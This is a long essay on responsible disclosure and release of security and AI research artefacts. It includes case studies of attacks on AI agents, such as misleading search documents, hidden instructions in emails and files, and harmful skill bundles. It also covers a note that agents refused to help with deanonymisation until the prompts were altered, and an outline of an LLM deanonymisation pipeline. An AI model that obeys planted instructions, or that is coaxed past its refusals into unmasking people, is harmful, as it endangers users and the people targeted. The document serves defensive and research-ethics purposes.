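### Flaws that nobody can fix

An embargo usually gives people time to fix a flaw, so an embargo on an unfixable flaw needs a different justification. Sometimes people can reduce the damage even though they can't remove the cause. Operators of vector databases can do this, and a few weeks' warning lets them act before the attack becomes widely known. The 90-day wait in the synthetic-data study had a similar purpose.

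If there is no such work to do, the team should publish promptly and decide separately how much detail to include. Transluce's policy separates these decisions. Under its exception for hazardous information, Transluce can withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially where nobody could feasibly patch the flaw. It can also sometimes give developers more detail than the public. People can then learn that a product is unsafe without getting instructions for exploiting it.

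When a flaw can't be fixed, the only protection left is to warn customers, who would otherwise go on entrusting data to a system they believe is safe. That warning has to be public, even though publishing the flaw can seem to help only attackers.

### Outside evaluators and the AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote its policy partly to meet AEF-1, a standard for outside organisations that test AI systems. The standard, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, appeared in December 2025. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations.

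Publishing the policy in advance lets the developer know the deadline before anyone finds a problem, so neither side can accuse the other of inventing rules to suit the case. A university group could do this with a single page on its website.

The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce is thus meeting a requirement it helped to set. Bak-Coleman (2026) goes much further in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, calling the evaluations covered by AEF-1 "clearly captured". He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers, and that no standard of this kind can stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

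The last objection matters for disclosure because an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to grant one more extension, or to classify an embarrassing vulnerability as something less urgent. Transluce also acknowledges that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its own policy, and promises in that case to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. A team offered special access should therefore negotiate the right to publish before it starts work, while it can still decline.

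### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in deployed cryptography are an extreme case of a shared flaw, because most of the internet depends on a handful of algorithms that no vendor owns. The companies told the US government first, and have said they consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

On 2 December, three US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency (NSA) separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, issued their own statement on 5 December. They named no algorithms and said that they had restricted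 access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact timelines of discovery.

Three days is a long time for a frightening and incomplete announcement to circulate. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond what the agencies had said. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the process "messy and confusing" and notes that some people online feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Many people also confused the secret findings with unrelated research on the newer encryption standards that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

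Experts tried to work out the missing details, and their answers differed. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had been briefed and advised people to assume that both main families of web encryption were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves.
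- Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he considered reliable that one particular elliptic curve was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense of the word.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

Valsorda's inference points to a general limit on withholding. Advice specific enough to act on reveals roughly where the flaw is. The agencies could have avoided this by giving vaguer advice, but then operators would not have known what to replace first.

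Soghoian worries most that panic will push organisations into a rushed migration, which costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. He also criticises the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is responsible for the civilian standards, for a short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. He would like independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk.

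The public cannot check the most important claims. People who have not been briefed cannot tell which algorithms are affected, or whether the attacks weaken them or defeat them completely. They have only the word of the companies and governments involved that there is no immediate threat. Because the companies keep the discovery dates secret, outsiders also cannot work out how long the embargo has lasted or compare it with Anthropic's 90-day limit. That limit covers software and may not apply to a flaw in mathematics, but it is the nearest public standard.

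Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most machine learning cases because a published method could put a great deal of stored and transmitted data at risk. Replacement standards already exist, so the delay has a purpose and a natural end. Anthropic took a different course in July, when no production system was affected. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher.

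Those attacks also differ in how easily others can verify them. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can run the HAWK code against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up, and although a computer-checked proof helps, experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. If the December findings are similarly subtle, even a partial release might not have settled the argument quickly.

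Telling a government first also carries a risk, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. If those rules take effect, a researcher who reports a flaw to get it fixed may lose control over whether anyone else hears of it.

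### When AI finds the same flaw, or reads the report

An embargo relies on few other people finding the flaw before it ends. The separate discoveries in cryptography suggest that this is becoming less safe to assume. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, told a security mailing list that his projects faced a seemingly endless flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found that way, and to stop embargoing such flaws.

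A rough calculation shows why rediscovery matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance each week that somebody else finds the flaw. The chance that it is found within *n* weeks is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 8% for a 30-day embargo and 23% for a 90-day one. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, the figures become 36% and 74%. These rates are invented, but if the real one is close to 10%, a 90-day embargo mostly keeps the flaw secret from defenders, because somebody else will probably have found it before the embargo ends. This is a good argument for the shorter deadlines that Anthropic is adopting.

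The best reply to Stanley comes from Dahlman (2026), who argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that models had made flaws easier to find without making secure fixes equally easy to write. He argued that dropping embargoes would turn every report into an emergency and slow maintainers down further, rather than getting fixes out sooner. He also distinguished between a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer and one that took a company tens of thousands of dollars of computing to discover.

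Before proposing a deadline, a team can test how easily others could find the flaw by pointing a few cheap, widely available models at the same system, without hints. If the models find it repeatedly, the team should assume that attackers can too and ask for a quick temporary measure, such as disabling a feature, ahead of the full repair. If the models miss it and the team needed months of specialised work to find it, a longer embargo is easier to justify. Where possible, the team should run the test on a copy it controls, because the prompts describe what the team is looking for.

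Stanley also worried that maintainers paste embargoed reports into AI services to draft patches and advisories. The provider might train on that text, and a later model might repeat it to somebody else. Dahlman thought this was unlikely to happen before the embargo ended. The mailing lists in question allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a large model, and he thought even 90 days was probably too short for this to be the main worry.

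He was more concerned about the tools around the models. Some coding assistants can read files on a user's computer without asking, so they may send an unpublished exploit to a provider's server without anyone having decided to share it. A team can keep its reports and attack code on a machine without such an assistant, and ask recipients which AI services will process the report. If the flaw is in one of those services, a report processed there may at least reach the right company, but a local model is safer for other reports.

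## Choosing between full, partial, delayed and restricted release

Once a team has estimated the effects, read its data agreements and warned the people who can act, it should decide separately how to release each artefact. It can publish the harmless parts, publish everything later, or share the artefact with only some people. If the team makes one decision for the whole study, the most dangerous file tends to determine it, and harmless files stay private too.

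### The forms of release

| Form | Whom it protects | What it costs science | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release: anyone can download the artefact | Users whose defenders would never apply for access | Nothing | Nobody can take it back |
| Redaction: the team removes the dangerous parts | People exposed to attackers who cannot supply the missing parts | Others cannot rerun the study exactly | Readers guess what is missing |
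| Defence-only release: a filter, patch or detector without the attack | Users of systems that adopt the defence | Outsiders cannot test the defence against the original attack | The defence shows what the attack looks like |
| Delayed release: everything, but later | Users of systems that somebody repairs in the meantime | Checking starts late | The date slips or never comes |
| Restricted access: approved applicants only | People exposed to casual misuse | Researchers without an institution may not qualify | A copy leaks, or nobody answers applications |
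| Results without targets: outcomes without the names of what the team attacked | The owners of those systems or records | Readers have to trust the outcomes | The remaining details identify a target |
| Description only: an account in words | People exposed to unskilled attackers | Others have to rebuild the work | A capable attacker rebuilds it too |

Full release is often the right choice even for work about vulnerabilities. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 AI models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe, and found references to them in more than 5,000 open-source projects. They released their data and code. An attacker could use the data to choose a project to attack, but could also have compiled much the same list without it, because the flags and the projects' code were already public. The paper describes the risky programming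 patterns in general terms and contains no working exploit, but readers can still check the main finding because counting references doesn't require one.

Redaction works when the missing part is hard to guess. An expert might need months to work out the quantities and temperatures missing from a chemical procedure, while any reader may be able to fill the gap in a jailbreak prompt in minutes. A team can test a redaction by giving the redacted version to a colleague who has not seen the original and letting them use a capable language model. If the colleague produces a working version within an afternoon, the redaction protects almost nobody and makes the study harder to check.

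Publishing only a description of an attack does not keep it from skilled attackers, who can rebuild it from any description detailed enough for another scientist to do so. It also makes failed replications hard to interpret. If a second team rebuilds the attack and it works half as often, the first result may be wrong, or the second team may lack a detail that the paper left out.

A delay should end on a fixed date rather than at an event such as the paper's acceptance, because journals reject papers and doctoral students leave. Some archives accept files under an embargo, so a team can upload them on the day it publishes the paper instead of relying on somebody to remember to release them later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and watched for misuse between them. A delay achieves little if the team isn't watching for anything and nobody needs the time to make repairs.

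### Four release decisions from 2026

Four recent papers on AI agents chose different combinations of these forms:

- Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports, and showed that misleading documents among the search results can distort those reports.
- *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* compared how well agents attack and repair software, using some flaws that were not yet public.
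- Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the emails, files and databases they read.
- Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, examined "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and found that several harmless-looking skills can do harm in combination.

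| Study | Released | Withheld | Can a reader check the main claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Evaluation code, aggregate results and a defence | The misleading documents, and the tools for making and placing them | Only indirectly, by writing new documents |
| *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* | Anonymised outcomes and analysis scripts | Private targets, exploit instructions, patches and full records of the runs | The arithmetic, but not the outcomes |
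| Shaw | The testing software and the method | Attack scenarios and the result of each, until the archival version of the paper | Not yet |
| Zhu and colleagues | A benchmark, under an access agreement | Nothing from approved users | Yes, with access |

Pan and colleagues report that with five misleading documents per question, an average of about 26% of the finished report followed the attacker's story, over 25 questions. Their measure compares the report's claims with those in the misleading documents, and gives more weight to claims that shape how a reader sees the topic. Without those documents, readers can see how the measure works but can't repeat the measurement. They could write their own, but a lower score might only mean that theirs were less persuasive.

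The defence is easier to check because other researchers can install it and test it against older attacks whose methods are public. It reminds the agent of the user's original question whenever the agent plans further research. On ten of the questions, it cut the attacker's share of the report from 38.5% to 18.3%.

Pan and colleagues published the attack method because people already use such agents in research and journalism, and defenders need to know what to guard against. They withheld the parts that would do most to make misuse easier. That reasoning is convincing for the tools that write and place the documents, but less so for all 125 documents. Each document supports a particular falsehood, such as a false account of progress in nuclear fusion, so someone spreading a different falsehood could use them only as examples. Publishing the documents on one harmless topic and sharing the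 rest with approved researchers would have let others check the measurement at little extra risk.

Readers of the study of nonpublic vulnerabilities can recompute its tables from the released outcomes, including the count of 115 attacker wins in the 117 rounds where a defender had changed the code. But they have to trust that the recorded wins are real, because the private test inputs and detailed scoring rules are also secret. The team also replaced the names of weakness types in its private collection with labels such as "Group 1". Because there were only five test environments, an attacker could learn what to look for from a weakness type listed next to a success rate.

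The team gives two reasons for withholding files. Coordinated disclosure is still under way, and published tasks and solutions could end up in later models' training data or search results, letting a model look up an answer instead of working it out. The first reason will no longer apply once the vendors have repaired the flaws, but the second still will. A team with both reasons should say which files it will release after the repairs and which it means to keep private, because readers may otherwise wait for files it doesn't plan to release. In this case, researchers can apply for controlled access to the test environments, and the team promises to help them reproduce the full study.

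The same study also tested three AI systems on 209 vulnerabilities that were already public. Two were better at attacking than at repairing, by 11.0 and 22.5 percentage points. The third was better at repairing by 6.7 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other researchers can repeat this comparison without access to the secret vulnerabilities. It can't confirm the results from the secret set, because the two sets differ in difficulty and scoring, but it gives readers some independent evidence on whether the balance between attack and repair varies between systems. Other teams with secret targets could add a similar public comparison.

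Shaw mainly argues that faulty tests have exaggerated how often attacks on agents succeed. An earlier benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker intended, even if the user's own task required that tool. Attacks in Shaw's recorded runs succeeded 21.7% of the time under this scoring. When Shaw also checked what the agent had done with the tool, the rate fell to 1.2%.

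Readers need the recorded runs to verify the difference. Shaw says the tables can be recomputed from them, but is withholding the results of individual scenarios until the archival version is public, and gives no date for that. Until then, readers can examine the testing software and try it on their own scenarios. The withholding is awkward because Shaw criticizes the earlier benchmark partly for keeping only overall percentages, which hid its errors, and Shaw's readers are now in much the same position.

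The delay also adds little safety. The attacks ran on simulated tools with invented addresses, and Shaw doesn't name anyone who needs the time to fix anything. Shaw says people could reuse the scenarios, but they could do so just as easily after the archival version appears. The scoring depends on what the agent did, so Shaw could probably have released the record of each tool call without the text of the attack.

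Zhu and colleagues' benchmark allows the fullest check. An approved researcher can rerun each of its 213 test cases directly, because each contains the original and altered skills, the user's request and the input files. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across three agent systems and eight language models.

It is less clear how restricted the benchmark is. Zhu and colleagues promise to give skill marketplaces time to make repairs, and to use an access agreement that bans redistribution and commercial reuse. But they also note on the paper's first page that the code and data are available on GitHub. Both statements could be true if the GitHub page holds only part of the material or a way to apply for the rest. If it holds the complete benchmark, the agreement does not bind people who download it without signing.

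The ban on commercial reuse could also shut out defenders, since many marketplaces and makers of security scanners are businesses. Determined attackers could build a similar benchmark themselves, because the paper describes the team's method in detail and the whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $8,000 in AI model fees. The restriction would therefore mainly prevent casual copying.

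### Who applies for access, and who decides

A promise of restricted access is only useful if somebody handles the requests. Zenodo, a free research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, offers a simple way to handle them. USENIX recommends using such archives' restricted-access features for sensitive artefacts in the artefact rules for its 2026 security conference. Files that aren't sensitive must still be public, so a team may need one record for the sensitive files and another for the rest.

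InvenioRDM's *Access requests* explains how to request access in the software that Zenodo runs on. A visitor fills in a form on the record's page, the software notifies the record's owner, and the visitor and owner can exchange comments. The owner then accepts or declines the request, and can set an expiry date for access.

The owner of a restricted record has to verify who is requesting access. Zenodo's help page *Access requests* gives the example of anonymised clinical trial data that only medical professionals may see. Few machine learning researchers have any training in checking whether a stranger is a medical professional. The owner is usually an author of the study too, so a critic who suspects a mistake needs permission from the person who may have made it. Teams can reduce this problem by publishing their criteria for access, promising an answer within a few weeks and naming someone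 outside the team who can review a refusal.

Wittmann and colleagues did not make these decisions themselves for the protein-design study they published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous proteins. The study showed that AI tools can redesign such a protein, such as the poison ricin, so that the software no longer recognises it. *The Paraphrase Project* summarises how the team tested the software with four commercial DNA companies and developed patches that greatly improved detection.

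Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who co-wrote the study, described its release in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for about two years. The team published only after companies had widely adopted the patches. It asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what to share. Some urged full transparency so that others could reproduce the work, and some preferred restraint.

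The team settled on tiered access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. The tiers run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software, so a scientist who needs only the summaries doesn't have to receive the software. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also proposes tiers based on risk, and adds that managing access allows oversight of how people use the tools, which isn't possible with anonymous downloads.

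*Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage dangerous information. Readers can check the study's main claim by applying to IBBIS, but they can do part of the work without the restricted files. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues studied the risk in the laboratory with harmless stand-in proteins. Several of them also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent check, but outsiders could use the same approach.

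### Terms, costs and what happens when authors leave

Users approved by IBBIS sign an agreement that is suited to the material they receive and includes non-disclosure terms. These terms are a form of secrecy, even if many more people share the secret, although Microsoft says the system provides responsible access "rather than relying on secrecy". They may be justified for software that helps disguise toxins, but they should not stop a user from publishing that a result failed to replicate.

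Zenodo controls who can open the files, but a team has to supply its own agreement on what people may do with them. A sensible agreement would name the permitted purpose, ban redistribution and attempts to identify people, require users to report leaks, set a date for deleting the files, and state that users may publish critical findings. The team will usually have trouble enforcing the agreement against someone in another country, so checking applicants properly matters more than adding clauses.

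A team using Zenodo can also release more than it intends because, according to *About collaboration and sharing*, permission to view a restricted record covers all its current and future versions. If a team approves 20 people for a redacted set of prompts and later uploads the complete set as a new version, all 20 can open the complete set without being approved for it. A team can avoid this by keeping each level of sensitivity in a separate record.

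Owners can also create a secret link for people without a Zenodo account, but recipients can forward it. On the repository of KTH, a university in Stockholm, guests receive a secret link that expires after a period the owner chooses, while account holders keep access until the owner revokes it, according to KTH's *Access requests*. Neither expiry nor revocation deletes copies that people have already downloaded.

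Handling applications takes money or time. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to store the sensitive material and run the programme permanently, modelled on Stanford University's endowed hundred-year study of AI. Zenodo is free, but someone still has to read the applications. A team that receives 30 a year and spends two hours on each would need 60 hours a year, and research grants rarely pay for work after a project ends.

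The greatest weakness of a restricted Zenodo record is that new readers depend on its owner to answer requests. Zenodo's staff cannot grant access to anyone else's record or pass on the owner's personal information, according to *Can I gain access to a restricted record's files?* If the owner stops answering, the archive can keep the files for decades while nobody new can read them. A team can prevent this by giving a second person permission to manage the record and approve applicants. That person needs a Zenodo account and should be someone likely to stay, such as a research librarian or the head of the laboratory.

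The IBBIS arrangement allows for its authors' departure, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. It also includes a procedure for declassifying material when the risk subsides. Microsoft's account doesn't give the size of the endowment or the number of applications, so it is hard to tell how well the system works or what it would cost to copy. A small university team could not fund a permanent committee for one attack tool, but it could adopt the cheaper parts, such as an outside reviewer, a named successor and a date for reconsidering the restrictions.

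### Reviewing the record instead of the reader

*Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a public dataset of reports of flaws in AI models, collected by 0DIN, a Mozilla programme. The dataset is updated weekly, requires no application for access, and has two levels of detail. Most records contain a summary, the type of flaw, the affected model and the name of the researcher who found it. A small group that 0DIN has reviewed also includes the prompts that trigger the flaw, the model's responses, versions of the prompt for particular industries, and signatures for detecting the attack.

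Readers can learn about a flaw from the summaries, but they need the full records to test properly whether it exists. 0DIN puts the detection signatures with the full records rather than the summaries, which makes sense because a signature describes the attack it detects.

Once 0DIN approves a record, anyone can download it under a licence that allows copying and reuse with attribution. Nobody has to apply for access or sign an agreement. Open release suits a jailbreak that a provider has already blocked, since the prompt gradually becomes harmless, but it would not suit hospital records, which stay sensitive even after repeated review.

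0DIN also sells the detailed records through a commercial threat feed. A business that sells early access to attack details has a reason to keep them out of the public dataset for longer than safety requires. If 0DIN published its approval criteria and a target release date for each record, that would help outsiders judge whether it was withholding records for safety or for profit.

### Matching the artefact to the form

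The choice depends on the artefact and on how much risk its release would add. The risk is low if attackers could already obtain something comparable. It is medium if release would noticeably help them but defenders can respond, or if the likely harm is limited. It is high if release would expose people to serious harm that nobody could prevent or undo.

| Artefact | Low added risk | Medium added risk | High added risk |
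|---|---|---|---|
| Attack code | Full release | Delayed release on a fixed date | Description in the paper, with restricted access to the code |
| Trained attack model | Full release | Restricted access | No release, but the team runs tests for defenders on request |
| Prompts | Full release | Redaction until the provider has acted, then full release | Restricted access |
| Collection of test attacks | Full release | A public sample, with restricted access to the rest | Restricted access, with a comparable public collection |
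| Records about real people | Full release if the people agreed to it | Restricted access through the original data provider | Summary statistics for large groups |
| Embeddings of private text | Noisy vectors, after testing | Restricted access | Only the code that computes them |
| Logs and outcomes | Full release | Anonymised outcomes for each run | Totals, with the logs open to an approved checker |
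| Defences and evaluation code | Full release | Full release | Full release, unless they reveal the attack |

A data agreement or privacy law overrides every entry in the table. For example, a team that trained a generative model on controlled NIH genomic data cannot give approved outsiders access to the model, however low the risk.

Within the law, a team should choose the most open form of release that removes most of the added risk. The inversion models that Elaasar and Lopes withheld seem to belong in the medium column, because others can retrain them from the released code. Under restricted access, a hospital could apply for a model and test its own stored embeddings without paying to train one. An attacker would probably find it easier to train a new model than to apply with a name and an affiliation.

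If a team can't decide between two columns, it should usually start with the more restrictive one, because it can loosen restrictions later but can't recall an artefact once it is released. The exception is when defenders need the artefact immediately, for example because attackers are already using the same method. In either case, the record's public description should include a review date, perhaps a year ahead, and the name of the person who will do the review.

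## A worked case: the 2026 deanonymisation study that withheld its code and data

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026) showed that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real people, or to other accounts, cheaply and in large numbers. The team, led from ETH Zurich, published its results and an outline of the method but withheld the code and data. The decision is hard to judge because no patch can protect people whose posts are already public, and because the team's reasons for withholding the code seem at first to contradict its reasons for publishing the paper.

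### What the attacks achieved

The team tested two kinds of attack. In the first, an AI agent with web access received a single profile, stripped of names and links, and tried to identify its owner. It correctly identified 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, for $1 to $4 per profile. Including the failed attempts, each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. The team estimates that the same work would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

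The second attack matches two large collections of profiles in four stages. In the Extract stage, a language model picks out details in a person's posts that could help identify them. The Search stage compares embeddings of those details, without inverting them, to reduce thousands of candidates to a shortlist. In the Reason stage, a language model chooses the most likely match or decides that there is none. The Calibrate stage ranks the matches by confidence so the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

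The team reports two measures of success:

**precision = correct matches ÷ all matches offered**

**recall = correct matches ÷ all people who could have been matched**

On Hacker News, the agent correctly identified 226 of 338 people (67% recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (90% precision). It therefore named about 251 people, about 25 of them wrongly, and gave no answer for the other 87 or so. An attacker who answers only when more confident gets higher precision but lower recall.

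In the main matching test, the team searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, the new method had a recall of 45.1%, matching about 445 people correctly and four or five wrongly. A classical method, adapted from a 2008 attack on film ratings, had a recall of 0.1%, or about one person. The comparison is a little unfair to the classical method, which was not designed for career histories. But the new method also did better on film discussions from Reddit, where its recall was 8.5% at 90% precision. For people who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both sets of posts, its recall was 48.1%.

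Precision matters for the release decision because it determines whether an attacker has to check the results. At 90% precision, one match in ten points to the wrong person, but at 99% only one in a hundred does, so an attacker could act on the whole list.

Every LinkedIn user in the test did have an account among the 89,000, however, and a real attacker would not know that. Let π be the share of targets who have an account in the collection, *R* the recall, *W* the share of those targets who get a wrong match, and *F* the share of the remaining targets who get any match at all. Then:

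**precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)**

Suppose, for illustration, that *R* is 45% and that *W* and *F* are both 0.5%. If every target has an account, precision is 99%. If only one in 100 does, precision falls to 47%, because most of the matches are for targets who have no account. The attacker can compensate by keeping only the most confident matches. In a test on Reddit histories, the team estimated that a simpler version of the attack would still have about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

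### How the team limited harm during the study

The team reduced the possible harm well before it decided what to release, mainly through its choice of test subjects. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen explains that researchers should not unmask anonymous people to test an attack, and could not easily confirm their identities if they did.

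For the large Hacker News tests, the team therefore used people who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. It removed the link and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the attack could find the connection again. A correct match revealed only what the person had already posted. For Reddit, the team divided each person's history into two artificial accounts, either by date or by discussion group, and tried to match the halves, which required no real names.

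The Anthropic interviews were an exception. The agent identified 9 of the 125 scientists interviewed, none of whom had published their identities alongside their answers. The team checked the matches by hand and did not reveal the names. ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study, and the paper notes that an earlier study had already run a similar attack on the interviews. The earlier attack is a weak justification for a second one, which can expose people the first missed. The earlier study had linked only six interviews to published work, so if both counts are right, at least three of the nine were new.

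The safer tests also limit what the study can show. Commenters on *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, the copy of the blog post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the test subjects had not been trying to stay anonymous. The paper accepts that its success rates may be too high for this reason. A whistleblower who avoids mentioning a city or an employer would presumably be harder to find than somebody who links to a CV. The study therefore measures the risk least accurately for the people a release could harm most.

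### What the team published and withheld

| Part of the study | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Web-searching agent | Success rates and cost per profile | The agent, its exact prompts and its tool configurations |
| Matching pipeline | The four stages, the models used, the results, and ablations (tests with stages removed) | The code |
| Test data | How the team collected, filtered and split it | The processed datasets |
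| People identified | Totals | Names and identities |

The ablations are useful to defenders as well as attackers. On the LinkedIn test, the embedding search alone had a recall of 4.4% at 99% precision. Most of the danger at that precision came from the language model's reasoning, so a platform could not protect its users just by making their posts harder to search by similarity.

The team published the prompts for the split Reddit histories in an appendix, so it withheld less of the pipeline than the lack of code suggests. A competent programmer could probably rebuild that version from the paper, with some work to connect and tune the stages. The team withheld more of the agent, which makes sense because a ready-to-run agent would require the least skill from a new user.

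The case for withholding the data is strong, as it is for most scraped data about real people. Releasing the processed versions would also give attackers summaries of each person's traits. Lermen and colleagues argue that real profiles should not become research artefacts just because they were public at the time of the study. Other scientists can't use the exact test set, but they can build a similar one by following the same procedure.

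### Whether the team's two arguments are compatible

The paper justifies publication by arguing that the capability is already widely available to any moderately sophisticated actor with existing models. It withholds the code on the grounds that releasing it would make it trivial to try the attack on people who really are anonymous. These two arguments can't both hold for everyone, because the code would add nothing for people who already had the capability.

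*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li's earlier study of the Anthropic interviews, combined the same two arguments. In both papers, the arguments can both be true if they concern different people, provided the paper does not supply what unskilled attackers lack. In the marginal-harm formula, the success rate without the code would be high for skilled attackers and low for unskilled ones. Suppose the code would raise the success rate of 100 skilled misusers from 50% to 52%, and that of 1,000 unskilled misusers from 1% to 31%. Releasing it would add two successful attacks by the first group and 300 by the second. But if the unskilled misusers could already succeed 28% of the time with an ordinary chatbot, the code would add only 30 successful attacks by that group. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for withholding depends mostly on what unskilled people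 can already do.

Li also tried the attack without any programming, by typing requests into chatbots that can search the web, and reports similar success. Someone who wants to identify one person may therefore need no code. Li's targets were unusually easy to find, though, because they had described research projects that led to published papers. Lermen reports that agents sometimes refused to help until the team made small changes to the prompts. A working set of prompts would spare an unskilled person that trial and error, so there was still some reason to withhold the agent's prompts.

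Nobody can compare tens of thousands of accounts by chatting with a model, so attacks on that scale need the matching pipeline. The team names governments, advertisers and organised scammers among the likely misusers, and most of these can pay a programmer to build one. Withholding the code would mainly hinder people with some money and no technical skill, such as a small group of harassers who want to unmask everyone on a forum. Such groups could do serious harm, but there are probably far fewer of them than of people who want to identify one former partner or employee. Coding assistants also make it easier for these groups to build the pipeline from a description.

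A critic could point out that defenders need the tool too. The paper suggests that researchers check whether AI agents could identify the people in a dataset before releasing it, but a university following this advice has to build its own attack first. The team could reply that most of its recommended defences do not require the code. Platforms can limit bulk downloads and detect automated scraping, and AI providers can monitor for misuse. This is a fair answer for platforms but not for the university. Restricted access to the code would have helped the university, but the paper's open-science statement does not offer it.

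A critic could object that the paper already gives too much away, because attackers can learn from it which approach works and how little it costs. Lermen concedes that publishing the results and "approximate methods" carries some risk of speeding up misuse. The team answers that people cannot take precautions against a danger they don't know about, and that it is better to warn them while the attack still takes some effort. One LessWrong commenter likewise thought it better for a well-meaning researcher to do this first, and compared it to responsible disclosure. No vendor can fix years of old posts, but a warning lets users change what they post from now on.

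Printing the prompts is harder to defend against this critic. The prompts help other researchers understand the results, but the public warning would have been just as clear without them. If the team thought releasing code would make the attack too easy, it should have explained why printing the prompts for one version of the pipeline would not.

### The precedents for withholding the code

According to the open-science statement, earlier researchers often withheld code for such attacks because there is typically no defence once the data is available. The statement cites three papers as examples, but only one of them clearly fits.

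The oldest is *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008). Netflix had published the film ratings of about 480,000 subscribers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, could identify that person's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They also compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches. They kept this sample small because IMDb's terms restricted automated collection.

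Narayanan and Shmatikov's paper doesn't mention withholding code. It includes the algorithm, the scoring formula and the parameter values, which are enough for a programmer to rebuild the attack. Lermen and colleagues adapted the attack as their classical baseline. Narayanan and Shmatikov left out the names of the two people, but they listed several films that one of them had rated and what the ratings suggested about his politics and religion. A reader with the Netflix data might have been able to find his record from those titles, so the examples may have put him at greater risk than any code would have.

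Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, did almost the opposite of what the citation implies. He studied records of 476,532 students on edX, Harvard and MIT's online learning platform. The universities had altered the data so that each student would share certain characteristics with at least four others. Cohen found students who were still unique, searched LinkedIn by hand for 135 of them, and identified three with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. All three had failed to complete a course, which their LinkedIn profiles did not reveal.

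Cohen published the code for his analysis but withheld the dataset. He had reported the problem after identifying the first student, and Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the data with a heavily redacted version, so the code was of little use to anyone who had not already downloaded the original. The posts in the 2026 study are still public, so withholding a copy of them does much less to stop an attack, and the code is the main thing left to withhold.

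Li set the precedent by withholding the tools, code and detailed prompts. Li tried to identify the interviewees in 24 interviews that mentioned published work and found the matching publications for six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee outright.

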